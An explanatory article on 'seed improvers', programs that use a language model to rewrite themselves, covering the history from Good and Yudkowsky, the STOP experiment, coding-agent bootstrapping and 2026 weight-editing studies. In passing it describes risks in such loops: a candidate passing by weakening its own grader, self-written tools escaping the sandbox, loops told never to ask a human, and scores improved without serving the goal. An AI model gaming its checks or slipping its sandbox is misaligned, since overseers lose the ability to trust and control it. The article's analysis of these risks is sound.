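# Seed improvers: how a language model might program its own successor

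## What a seed improver is and where the idea came from

A seed improver is a computer program that uses a language model to write a better version of itself. People write the first version, which can be quite short. The model then proposes changes, the program tests them, and the best new version repeats the process. In the most ambitious form of the idea, the loop eventually produces a new, more capable language model as well. That form is still hypothetical, but researchers have built parts of it since 2023.

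A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text, including program code. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that store what it has learned and determine how it behaves. Training and running a model both take processing power, called compute. On its own, a model only turns one piece of text into another. For longer tasks, programmers surround it with ordinary software called a scaffold, or in some papers a "harness". The scaffold includes prompts to send to the model, a memory for earlier results, tools, tests, and the program that determines when to call the model and what to do with its answers. A language model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code over many steps is a coding agent. A seed improver is the first scaffold in a series, and its job is to improve code, including its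 own.

### New software or a new model

When people say that a model programs its own successor, they may mean that it rewrites its scaffold while its weights stay the same, which produces a successor scaffold. They may also mean that the process produces new weights, and so a successor model. As an example of the first kind, a model might change a scaffold that generates one solution to each problem so that it generates ten and keeps the one that passes the most tests. The agent will probably solve more problems, but the model itself will not have improved. A successor model could go further, because new weights can bring abilities that the old ones did not support under any scaffold.

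Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) express the same distinction in symbols in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. They describe an agent as a model with weights θ joined to a scaffold Σ. A step of self-improvement changes either θ<sub>t</sub> to θ<sub>t+1</sub> or Σ<sub>t</sub> to Σ<sub>t+1</sub>. They say scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to undo, while weight changes are slower but more stable and benefit many tasks.

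The difference matters to anyone supervising such a system. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that an auditor who checks only whether the model has changed will miss a rewritten scaffold. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.) The paper also distinguishes rewriting the scaffold from using more compute on each question, which searches more thoroughly within the limits of the existing model and scaffold but produces no successor to either.

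Koch (2026) argues in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* that what "itself" refers to depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If an outside training program changes a model's weights, the model has not modified itself. If the boundary includes both the model and the training program, the same event can count as self-modification by the larger system. Koch adds that widening the boundary changes the subject and gives the original model no new power over itself. By that standard, a frozen model that rewrites its scaffold is one part of an agent changing another part.

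AI companies tend to have the successor model in mind. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, describes an essay in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides AI development into stages of increasing autonomy. In the first stage, people write all the code. Chatbots that help with coding come next, then coding agents, then agents that delegate work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", agents design and train the models that succeed them.

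### From the ultraintelligent machine to seed AI

The idea is much older than language models. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the best-known early version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). His argument starts with a machine that already outdoes every human being, and the successor it designs is a whole new machine. Good thought that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both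 to build the first one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, wanted to start from something weaker, which he called a "seed AI". He was using the term by 7 September 1998, when he told a mailing list about a half-finished draft whose alternative titles included "The Art of Seed AIs" (*SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, 1998). He gave some of his reasoning in a second message that day, *Human AI to superhuman* (1998). He expected progress to stall when the AI had to understand its own architecture, because that understanding is the main requirement for rewriting a program. Once past that point, he thought the AI would improve in a sudden jump.

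A year later, in *Re: AI* (1999), Yudkowsky claimed to have coined the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. Such an AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build radically better technology.

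The fullest treatment of the idea was *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a long paper on how one might build a mind out of specialised parts. It defines a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each version of a system builds a more capable next version. Yudkowsky argued that this would help only once the system had some intelligence to apply, so it could not produce intelligence from an unintelligent core. The paper also describes a chicken-and-egg limit. A weak AI can understand only small parts of itself, so it would have to start by improving small parts, using clear measures of performance that its programmers supplied. In a message titled *Re: AI: This is how we do it* (2002), Yudkowsky guessed that building general intelligence would take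 80 percent of the effort, making it self-improving 10 percent, and making it "Friendly", meaning safe for people, the remaining 10.

Later summaries were less cautious. The *Seed AI* page on the discussion site LessWrong describes a program that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention", a condition that is not in the 2002 definition.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels. Self-modification alters the code without making it better, as when a computer virus disguises itself. Self-improvement tunes a program but leaves its basic method alone, and the gains soon shrink. Recursive self-improvement requires the system to become better at improving itself, and it can replace the original method entirely, more than once. Adding more hardware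 of the same kind does not qualify, because a system that buys more memory runs better but is no better at improving itself. A system that invents a faster type of memory might be. Working on its own code is also not enough for a program to qualify. Yampolskiy gives the example of running an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own source code. It might gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

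If most of the source code changes from one generation to the next, it is hard to say what the "self" in self-improvement is. Yampolskiy instead considers a system that builds a different system, one better at achieving the same goals. This is close to what people now mean by a successor. Yampolskiy also describes two ways to find improvements. One is to search all programs up to some length for one that provably does better, which would work in theory but takes far too much computation. The other is to give the system enough scientific competence to engineer and test its own replacement, which language models have since made practical to try. In 2015 it was an open problem whether any system could deliberately invent something more capable than itself, and Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. The paper also has a category for "indirect" improvement, in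 which people and AI systems do the design work together. AI companies today fit that category better than the fully automatic one, because their models write much of the code while people still direct and review the work.

### The phrase "seed improver"

The phrase "seed improver" comes from *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses "improver" for a program that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the best one. The seed improver is the simple, hand-written improver that starts the process. Zelikman and colleagues applied it to its own code, using OpenAI's GPT-4 as the model, and got improvers that did better on several programming tasks. In this original sense, a seed improver produces only successor scaffolds. Because the model itself stays the same, they wrote, "this is not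 full recursive self-improvement". They cite Good as a precursor, along with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

Yudkowsky's 2002 caution fits this experiment rather well. The system worked on a small part of itself, the scaffold, and relied on scores that people had defined. The big difference is that its intelligence came from a model that another organisation had already trained for other purposes.

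In early 2024, Wikipedia's article *Recursive self-improvement* gave the phrase a much broader meaning. It described a "seed improver" as a hypothetical architecture, an initial code base written by human engineers that would give a future language model the expert programming ability to plan, write, compile, test and run any software. The parts it listed included a loop in which the model prompts itself, a starting goal such as "improve your capabilities", and tests to catch any loss of ability. The article suggested that the system might also copy itself to share out work, give itself a long-term memory, develop new model architectures and plan new computer chips. This description covered both successor scaffolds and successor models without distinguishing between them.

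It is unclear how directly one sense grew out of the other. For its hypothetical architecture, the article cited Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* and a summary of that book, all of which predate the 2023 experiment. It mentioned the experiment further down, as one example of research in the area. The passage was still in place in March 2026, but editors had removed it by December 2026, so the term has no single authoritative definition. In both versions, people write a first scaffold and a model carries on from there, but the versions differ in how far the model is supposed to get.

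### What language models changed

Good and Yudkowsky did not need to distinguish a successor scaffold from a successor model. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that people had designed, part by part, in source code. Such an AI could in principle read its code, work out what each part did and write a better version, so rewriting its program would mean rewriting its mind. An older LessWrong entry, *Recursive self-improvement*, however, lists neural networks among the architectures that would have a harder time improving themselves, since nobody had designed them for it.

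Language models are neural networks that learned to program well from examples, without first having to understand how they themselves work. The people who build them do not fully understand this either. Anthropic wrote on the front page of its interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside such models, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Because it can program, a language model can read and rewrite its scaffold and the code that trains models like it. But its own abilities lie mostly in its weights, which are billions of numbers with no named functions or comments to explain them. The usual way to change the weights is to train the model, which means preparing data and running an optimisation procedure to compute the new numbers.

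Two experiments from November 2026 show that this barrier is not absolute. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and its hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while it works. They blocked every form of training, but the model could run Python code and test edits to its weights by answering practice problems with and without them. In its best session, it raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Among other things, it fixed a tendency to run out of space before answering. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times. Smaller models from the same family did badly. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted one that cut its accuracy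 from 47.5 percent to zero.

Even the large model gave up on its edits in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems. Every session also started again from the original weights, so no edited model went on to edit itself. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, did have the edited model write the next round of edits. Their model, also with 27 billion weights, wrote programs that compared its internal activity on problems it had got right and problems it had got wrong, then typically weakened whatever pattern went with the errors. After each round, the best of eight candidate edits became permanent if it improved the score on a hidden set of problems. Over five rounds, accuracy on a separate test rose from 76.30 to 77.75 percent, or about seven problems in 500, though no edit from the fifth round was kept.

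By the definition above, these are successor models because their weights are new. Both original models found useful changes by measuring their own activity and trying things out, rather than by reading their weights the way a programmer reads source code. Each made a small correction to a network that people had already designed and trained, whereas Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to understand its own architecture well enough to replace it.

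## The parts of the starting code base and one turn of the loop

The 2024 Wikipedia description listed four main parts of a seed improver's starting code: a loop in which the model prompts itself, tools for programming, a goal, and tests that catch any loss of ability. Ordinary coding agents already have versions of all four, and their makers have published much about how these parts work and fail.

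### The four parts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a program's tests. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs that tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message and no tool request. By then the model may have edited many files.

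At that point Codex returns control to a person. A seed improver has to carry on alone, so its scaffold must turn the result of one round into the prompt for the next. A written instruction can be enough for this. In autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent experiments with the code that trains a model. Its instructions tell it never to stop and never to ask a human, according to notes titled *karpathy/autoresearch*.

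Long loops tend to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, because the prompt grows with every tool call. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version, which may leave out something the model needs later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes another problem: Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared the limit. Engineers fixed this by having the scaffold restart with a fresh context. Anthropic gives this fix as an example of how a scaffold's assumptions can become outdated as models improve. A seed improver that switched to a successor model would have the same problem, because its scaffold would still contain workarounds for the old model's weaknesses.

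The tools take a command or new text from the model and return file contents, error messages or test results. An agent can work with very few of them. Martin Monperrus, a professor of software technology at KTH in Stockholm, built an agent whose only tool runs typed commands. The model completed its task by using standard Unix commands such as `cat` and `sed` to read and edit files.

An agent that can run commands can also write better tools for itself, and *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) argues that agents can already improve their own code this way. The project's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, describes a starting agent that "can just about perform" the task of improving itself. It lacks tools for editing files efficiently and finding its way around a large program, but it has what it needs to build them.

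A tool's command can crash or never finish, but it is more serious if a tool can do more than anyone intended. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools that users add from elsewhere, which have to provide their own safeguards. If a seed improver writes itself a new tool, its designers need to ensure that the tool also runs inside the sandbox.

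The goal is the vaguest part of the hypothetical design. "Improve your capabilities" gives the model no way to tell whether a particular change has helped. People who run such loops in practice add a measurement and some limits. Fortune (2026) reports that one commentator named the pattern in autoresearch "the Karpathy Loop". The agent gets one file that it may change, one number to improve and a fixed time for each experiment. Karpathy has said that this works for any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. General capability does not obviously qualify, since it covers many skills and a broad test of them is slow and expensive. GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, offers a similar tool called Autoloop, in which the user describes a goal in plain English and names the files to work on. Such loops can keep changes that improve the number without serving the goal, a problem that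 a later section discusses.

The tests take a candidate version and return a list of passes and failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests are hard and should start with a low pass rate. Regression tests check that the agent can still do everything it used to do, and it should pass nearly all of them. Once the agent reliably passes a capability test, that test can join the regression suite.

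Regression tests can miss many changes in behaviour. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite eight modules of a small coding agent whose scaffold is a few hundred lines of Python. Some rewrites were meant to preserve the agent's behaviour, and others contained a related mistake, such as storing the result of a function whose answer changes over time. After two people checked the rewrites, 253 harmless ones and 217 behaviour-changing ones remained. The project's own tests rejected 25.3 percent of the behaviour-changing rewrites. The researchers also generated new tests, selecting suites that caught small faults planted in the code. These rejected 59.9 percent of the behaviour-changing rewrites and 4.0 percent of the harmless ones. Each decision took 3.5 seconds and needed no call to a model, so an agent could run these tests on every change. But tests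 of this kind compare new behaviour with old behaviour, so they cannot show whether a change is an improvement.

Another gap is that most software tests check only the code, but an agent's ability depends on how the code and the model work together. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues kept the model fixed and ran 35 consecutive releases of a scaffold called Qwen Code on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks. They found no statistically significant improvement in the number of tasks solved, although later releases used nearly twice as much text and nearly twice as many tool calls. Every specific decline in quality they documented had passed the project's automated checks. These were normal releases of a software product rather than self-modifications, but a seed improver that relied on similar tests would miss such declines too.

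### One turn of the loop

The parts combine into a short program. In the pseudocode below, `current` is the version of the agent in charge, and the numbers mark the eight steps of a turn.

```
current = seed_code
best    = grade(run_isolated(current, tasks))
history = []

while budget remains:
    evidence  = current.read(own_code, history)       # 1 read
    idea      = current.choose(goal, evidence)        # 2 choose a change
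    candidate = current.write(idea, copy_of_code)     # 3 write it
    output    = run_isolated(candidate, tasks)        # 4 run it
    result    = grade(output)                         # 5 score it
    history.add(idea, output, result)
    if result > best and passes_old_tests(candidate): # 6 keep or discard
        best    = result
        current = candidate                           # 7 hand over

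# 8 repeat
```

Suppose the current agent edits files by replacing one piece of text with another, and it sometimes changes the wrong place because the same text appears twice. It has solved 24 of 40 practice tasks.

The turn starts with the agent reading its own code and the record of what went wrong (step 1). Besides failures on practice tasks, the record can include bugs the agent runs into during ordinary work and feedback from the people it talks to, as with the coding agent described in *Ouroboros* (2026). In the example, the record contains several tasks that failed after a misplaced edit.

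The model then chooses a change (step 2). It could propose almost anything, so some systems narrow the choice. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes one, called Self-Harness, that considers only changes that are supported by evidence and can be made through the editable parts of the scaffold. In this example, the model might decide that the editing tool should reject a replacement when the text to be replaced occurs more than once, and request a longer passage. The model writes this change into a copy of the code (step 3), so that a mistake cannot stop the running program.

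Next the scaffold starts the copy in a sandbox and gives it the 40 tasks (step 4). Many candidates crash here. In autoresearch, the agent may try to fix an easy bug a few times before it gives up on the idea. The instructions limit each run to five minutes, and the code enforces that limit.

Suppose the copy solves 28 tasks. The grader records the result (step 5), but the four extra tasks may be luck. If the agent has a 60 percent chance of solving each task, its total will often vary by three or more between runs of the same code. Anthropic recommends running each task several times for this reason. An agent that solves a task 75 percent of the time will solve it three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time.

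The decision to keep or discard the copy (step 6) depends on the new score and the old tests. In autoresearch, the agent uses the version-control program git to save an improved version, or to restore the earlier one if the change made things worse. The agent should run all the old tests each time because, as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* points out, two changes that are harmless separately may cause a failure together.

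*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) shows how quickly damage can build up otherwise. In its experiments, agents made three successive changes to a program, each building on the code from the last, without seeing the tests for earlier changes. At most 24 percent of these sequences stayed fully correct to the end. When the earlier tests still passed, however, code by agents was as good a starting point for further work as code by human developers. The paper therefore recommends that agents run the earlier tests before they declare a task finished, while a fault is still easy to repair.

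If the copy passes, it takes over (step 7), then reads the record and writes the next change. In *Ouroboros*, other language models review each change before it becomes part of the agent that receives later tasks, though they may miss the same problems the agent misses. Some of the code should stay where the agent can't change it. In the pseudocode, the outer loop, the sandbox and the grader are not part of `current`, so no candidate can rewrite them. Putting them inside `current` would make the program more thoroughly self-modifying, but a candidate could then pass by weakening the test.

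The next turn (step 8) looks the same, but the agent now edits itself with its improved editing tool. Whether such gains add up has to be tested, and later sections describe agents that did improve on their first version.

### The later powers

The 2024 description also suggested what the system might later add to itself. Two of these additions are ordinary practice in 2026. One is copying itself to share out work, which usually means starting more sessions with the same model and scaffold, without moving the model's weights. In *Djinnlang*, Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) were surprised that their coding agents had worked out a system for this. The program was too long for one agent's context window, so the agents divided it into groups of functions, gave each group to an agent with its own copy of the file, and merged the results with a tool.

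Long-term memory is just as common, and Ren and colleagues treat it as a standard part of a scaffold. In its simplest form, it is a file that the agent reads at the start of a session and updates as it works. According to *Long-running Agents*, a programmer can build a working version of such an agent in an evening with a short script and one data file. The companies that sell these agents have mostly worked on security, monitoring and crash recovery.

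New model architectures fit only partly into the loop. Agents can already test changes to the training code of small models, as in autoresearch. A full-size successor is much harder to develop this way, because training one takes far more time and compute, and a design that works in a small model may not work in a large one.

Planning new computer chips is the part furthest from ordinary practice. Software helps engineers with many parts of chip design, but an agent that designs the chips for its own successor remains hypothetical. It could test a design in simulation, but would have to wait months for a factory to make the chip before running anything on it. That wait is too long for chip design to be a normal step in a loop that depends on quick trials.

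### Compilers that compile themselves

Programs that help to produce their own next version are much older than language models. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language that it translates. The first time, they have to translate it with another tool, such as an existing compiler or an interpreter, which runs source code directly. After that, the new compiler can translate its own source code without the earlier tool. Programmers call this process bootstrapping and the resulting compiler self-hosting. Hart and Levin wrote the first practical self-hosting compiler for the language Lisp at MIT in 1962.

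Bootstrapping is also a good test of a compiler. GCC, a widely used free compiler, normally builds itself three times, as GCC's *Makefile Targets* explains. The compiler already on the computer translates GCC's source code to produce stage 1. Stage 1 translates the same source code to produce stage 2, and stage 2 translates it to produce stage 3. Stages 1 and 2 may contain different machine code, because different compilers produced them. But they come from the same source code, so they should translate any program identically. Stages 2 and 3 should therefore match exactly. GCC's installation guide warns that a mismatch normally means that stage 2 has translated GCC incorrectly, which could be a serious bug.

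The process doesn't change the source code. To get a compiler that supports new features or finds better optimisations, people have to edit the source code and then rebuild the compiler.

### An agent that wrote another agent

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) repeated this process with coding agents. The experiment began with a specification, written by a language model, that describes in ordinary English what a coding agent should do. It is 926 words long, and an engineer can read it in under five minutes. It covers the commands and settings the agent accepts, how the agent should handle long conversations and errors, and the cycle of calling tools and reading the results.

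Monperrus gave this specification to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The whole prompt was "implement the spec in a single python file". Claude Code produced a working agent, agent 0, that needed no corrections by hand. Monperrus then gave agent 0 the same specification and the same prompt, and it wrote agent 1. Monperrus checked both programs by hand and found that both satisfied the specification. In the paper's notation, *F* is the process that takes a specification *s* and a coding agent and returns a new program:

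agent<sub>0</sub> = *F*(*s*, Claude Code)

agent<sub>1</sub> = *F*(*s*, agent<sub>0</sub>)

Claude Code corresponds to the compiler already on the computer, agent 0 to stage 1, and agent 1 to stage 2. In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, a blog post about the experiment, Monperrus calls the two agents "observationally equivalent", meaning that both pass the same tests against the specification. This standard is looser than GCC's. A language model may write a different program each time, so the two agents' code does not have to match line by line, and the agents could behave differently in cases the specification doesn't cover. Monperrus expects later generations to be equivalent as well, but the reported experiment ended with agent 1.

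The experiment therefore shows that a coding agent can reproduce itself from a short description, but not that it can improve itself. Agent 1 was meant to be the same as agent 0, and nobody scored one against the other. Both are Python programs that send text over a network to the same language model, and most of their ability comes from that model, which neither of them wrote. Of the parts above, agent 0 has a loop and tools, but no goal of becoming better and no tests to decide whether a new version should replace it.

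Monperrus concludes that if an agent can regenerate its code at any time, the specification is the thing to preserve, and improving the agent means improving the specification. The mathematician John von Neumann drew a similar distinction in the work on self-reproducing machines that he began in the late 1940s. Ren and colleagues describe how he separated the mechanism that builds a new machine from the description it follows, which can be copied and varied. In Monperrus's experiment, Agent 0 is the builder and the 926-word specification is the description. To turn the experiment into a seed improver, someone would have to let the agent vary the description or the code, and add a way to choose between the results.

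Monperrus reports two limits. The experiment succeeds only with recent, leading models, while older or smaller ones write programs that do not run or that behave incorrectly. It is also unclear how well the method works with much longer specifications. The software company StrongDM has published a specification of about 34,900 words for a system called Attractor, which suggests that length alone is not a barrier. But a longer specification describes more behaviour to check and may contradict itself in ways that appear only when several features interact. Monperrus recommends staying under 1,500 words. A person reading the specification also cannot detect a flaw in the model or the computer that carries it out, a danger Ken Thompson demonstrated for compilers in 1984.

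Henniger and colleagues found a way to check a much longer specification, for part of a compiler rather than an agent. In their language, Djinnlang, people write only exact statements of what a program should do. A language model writes the code and a mathematical proof that the code meets those statements, and a separate program checks the proof. The Djinnlang translator, which turns a specification into a list of things to prove, is itself specified in 4,088 lines of Djinnlang. First, a language model wrote a temporary translator in Python, which produced a list of 2,106 items from this specification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then wrote 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof over several days, at an estimated cost of $1,950. When the finished translator processed its own specification, it produced the same list, byte for byte, and it then ran the whole proof check on itself.

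This is closer to GCC's test than to a check by hand, and it covers a program far larger than agent 0. But it requires a specification in a precise formal language, and the specification can itself be wrong. Drafts of the translator's specification contained four bugs, which were discovered because the model could not prove false statements.

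## The first working example: the Self-Taught Optimizer

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, is an earlier and much smaller program than Monperrus's agents, but it tried to improve itself, while they only reproduced themselves. Zelikman and colleagues, most of them then at Microsoft Research, published it in October 2023, and the term "seed improver" comes from their work. They ran it mainly on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the scores are now of historical interest. The design is still worth studying in detail because it has few parts and each is exactly defined. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent systems, calls it a minimal form of the self-improvement loop.

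### Three definitions

STOP needs a language model *L* and a task. A task consists of a starting solution *s* and a utility function *u*, a program that gives any proposed solution a score. In the experiments the solutions are themselves short programs. An improver *I* is a program that takes all three and returns a new solution *s′*:

*s′* = *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)

Ideally the new solution scores much higher than the old one, though nothing in the definition guarantees it.

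To compare two improvers, STOP lets each of them work on the same set of tasks *D* and averages the scores of the solutions they return. This average is the meta-utility, written *û*:

*û*(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)), where the sum runs over every task (*u*, *s*) in *D*

An improver is also a program, so it can take the place of the starting solution, and the meta-utility can take the place of the utility function. That gives the recursion:

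*I*<sub>t</sub> = *I*<sub>t−1</sub>(*û*, *I*<sub>t−1</sub>, *L*)

Starting with the seed, *I*<sub>0</sub>, each improver receives its own code and a program that measures how good an improver is, then returns the next improver.

The meta-utility measures how well an improver handles ordinary tasks, and STOP uses this as a stand-in for how well it can improve improvers. Zelikman and colleagues had no direct measure of that second skill, which is hard to define without circularity. Their appendix describes a possible solution. The procedure flips a weighted coin that lands heads with probability λ. On heads, it scores the improver on an ordinary task. On tails, the improver produces a new improver, and the procedure repeats with that one. It ends after 1/λ flips on average, and the score rewards both skills. This method also takes more computation, and the experiments used the simpler average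 over ordinary tasks.

### The seed and one round of self-improvement

The seed improver is about twenty lines of Python, most of them the text of a prompt. Simplified, it does this:

```
def improve(solution, utility, model):
    prompt = ("Improve this program:", solution,
              "This code will score it:", utility.text)
    candidates = model.ask(prompt, copies=n)
    return max(candidates, key=utility)
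```

The prompt also describes the model as an expert programmer and includes an instruction to be creative. The improver sends *n* copies of the prompt in one batch, scores every answer and returns the best. It does not compare the best answer with the program it started from, so it can return a worse program.

The improver receives the utility function in two forms. It can run the function to get a score, and it can paste a text version, usually the function's source code, into the prompt. When Zelikman and colleagues replaced that source code with a description in plain English, the model produced substantial improvements less often.

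A small example with invented numbers shows what happens when the seed works on itself. Suppose *n* is three and the task is to write a program that predicts labels, starting from one that guesses at random. The seed puts its own code into the prompt as the program to improve, and the text of the meta-utility as the code that will score it. The model returns three new improvers:

- A asks for several candidates, keeps the best three and asks again.
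- B combines random pieces of text from two candidates.
- C is the seed with a slightly different prompt.

The seed then scores each candidate. It gives A the random-guessing program, and A calls the model to get better prediction programs and returns one that is right 66 percent of the time. Because the model's answers vary, the meta-utility repeats this several times and takes the average. Say A averages 66 percent, C averages 61 percent, and B averages 35 percent because most of its programs crash. The seed returns A, which becomes *I*<sub>1</sub>. In the second round, A applies its search method to its own code, and the best candidate it finds becomes *I*<sub>2</sub>.

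The model therefore works at two levels, first writing improvers and then writing programs for those improvers. This takes many calls, about 3,000 to GPT-4 in one round of one run. One benefit is that the model could not tailor an improver to the task during self-improvement, because the meta-utility's text showed only that the score was an average over some tasks, without showing the tasks.

### Results on parity with noise

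For the main experiment, Zelikman and colleagues wanted a problem that was hard, quick to score and not so well known that solutions were widely available online. They chose learning parity with noise. Each example is a labelled string of ten zeros and ones. A hidden rule picks out some of the positions, and the label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For example, if the hidden positions are the second, fifth and sixth, the string 0100110001 has three ones there, so its label is 1. The program sees 100 labelled strings and has to predict the labels of 20 new ones.

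Without noise, standard algebra finds the hidden positions quickly. But the task flips some training labels at random, about 5 percent in the version the model saw, and a single wrong label can make this method fail. Researchers believe the noisy problem is intractable for long strings, but with ten bits a program can try all 1,024 possible sets of positions and choose the one that agrees with the most labels. Random guessing scores 50 percent, so a good program can score much higher than a poor one.

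The researchers ran STOP five times with GPT-4 and tested each improver on 50 instances of the problem not used in the improvement. The seed scored about 61 percent. The average over the five runs rose through the first three rounds of self-improvement. Individual runs could still get worse from one round to the next, partly because the model's answers vary and partly because an improver that is better at writing parity programs may be no better at rewriting itself.

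Two simpler methods served as baselines, each with ten runs. The first prompted the model for a single improvement, with reasoning, and never used the score. It averaged 57.7 percent across the programs that worked and 49.6 percent across all programs, including those that failed. The second was a greedy loop that generated as many candidates as it could, kept the best one and repeated this until its budget ran out. It reached 64.2 percent.

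The greedy loop is the more informative comparison. It never rewrites itself, and a person could write it in a few minutes, yet it beats the seed by about three points. So if an improver beats the seed by a similar margin, the gain may come only from calling the language model repeatedly.

### Transfer to new tasks

Zelikman and colleagues next tested one of the better improvers from the parity runs, taken after four rounds, on five new tasks. It beat the seed on all five. The scores below are percentages from the later version of the paper.

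| Task | What the program must do | Starting program | Seed improver | Improver after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | Find true-or-false values for 50 variables that satisfy 200 short conditions | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Maxcut | Split a network in two so that the links between the halves weigh as much as possible | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Parity without noise | Predict the labels when all the training labels are correct | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |
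| String grid distance | Find a string at a given distance from another | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Quadratic assignment | Assign facilities to locations, taking preferences into account | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |

The first version of the paper reported the Maxcut scores as raw weights, 587.2 and 742.7. Reading the scores as a gain of about a quarter is safer than reading them as shares of the best possible cut.

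These are large gains on three or four of the tasks, and they show that the improver had not simply memorised something about noisy parity. But the improver's code, which Zelikman and colleagues print in full, suggests that much of the gain comes from making three times as many attempts. The seed sends the model one batch of prompts. The selected improver sends three batches of the same size, each at a different temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's answers vary, and returns the best answer from all three. If one answer in twenty contained a good 3SAT solver, six answers would include at least one good solver 26 percent of the time, and eighteen answers would do so 60 percent of the time. The improver also has a step that is supposed to adjust the temperatures according to the scores, but it has no effect because the adjusted values never reach the model.

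The rules allowed the extra attempts, since the seed was using only part of its budget, and GPT-4 did find a way to use more of it. But the transfer table has no column for the greedy loop, so it can't distinguish a better search method from a longer search. The question has come up again with later systems. *Dalek* cites a 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues in which automatically rewriting scaffolds did not consistently beat using more compute on each problem when both had the same budget.

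The STOP paper also proves a guarantee about new tasks. If the *n* tasks in *D* are independent samples from some larger collection, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the meta-utility of every improver up to *l* characters long is within ε of its true average over the whole collection, where

ε = √((*l* ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

and |Σ| is the number of different characters a program can contain. The bound covers the worst case and is very loose. For improvers of 2,000 characters and an alphabet of 100, bringing ε down to 0.1 would take more than 900,000 tasks. The parity experiment used five copies of one task. The evidence that its improvers work elsewhere is therefore the table, and the theorem adds little to it.

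### The strategies GPT-4 proposed

The model's ideas were more varied than the improver in the transfer test suggests. The most common was beam search, which keeps a short list of the best solutions so far and tries to improve each of them. Zelikman and colleagues point out that this resembles Tree of Thoughts, a well-known scaffold published in 2023, after the training data for their version of GPT-4 ended in September 2021.

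GPT-4 also often proposed genetic algorithms, which treat solutions as a population, combine pairs of them, make small random changes and keep the fittest. Many of these could not have worked because they changed random characters or joined the first half of one program to the second half of another, which nearly always breaks the code. A minority were reasonable because they used the language model to combine and change the solutions.

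Simulated annealing was rarer. It accepts some worse solutions, but fewer as the search goes on, so that the search does not get stuck on the first decent answer. Other improvers lowered the model's temperature as the budget ran down, or treated the choice of temperature as a multi-armed bandit problem, favoring the temperatures that had produced the best results.

One proposal was to split a program into its functions and improve them one at a time. If a program has five parts and the model gets each right half the time, it gets all five right in only one attempt in 32. If it works on each part separately, it needs about two attempts per part.

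These techniques are standard optimisation methods, and the researchers claim only that GPT-4 applied them to the use of a language model without being told to. Even that is hard to establish, because OpenAI has not published the training data. The researchers also note that some strategies were only proposed and never adopted in a later improver.

The paper's most elaborate example is an improver from the tenth round of one run. The first change varied the temperature, and the second made the improver stop early when it wasn't making progress. It began alternating between cautious and adventurous requests only in the seventh round, and in the eighth it began counting which kind worked better. This run was somewhat unusual, since later changes were usually smaller than early ones. A later change might, for example, add a cache or another item to a list of hints.

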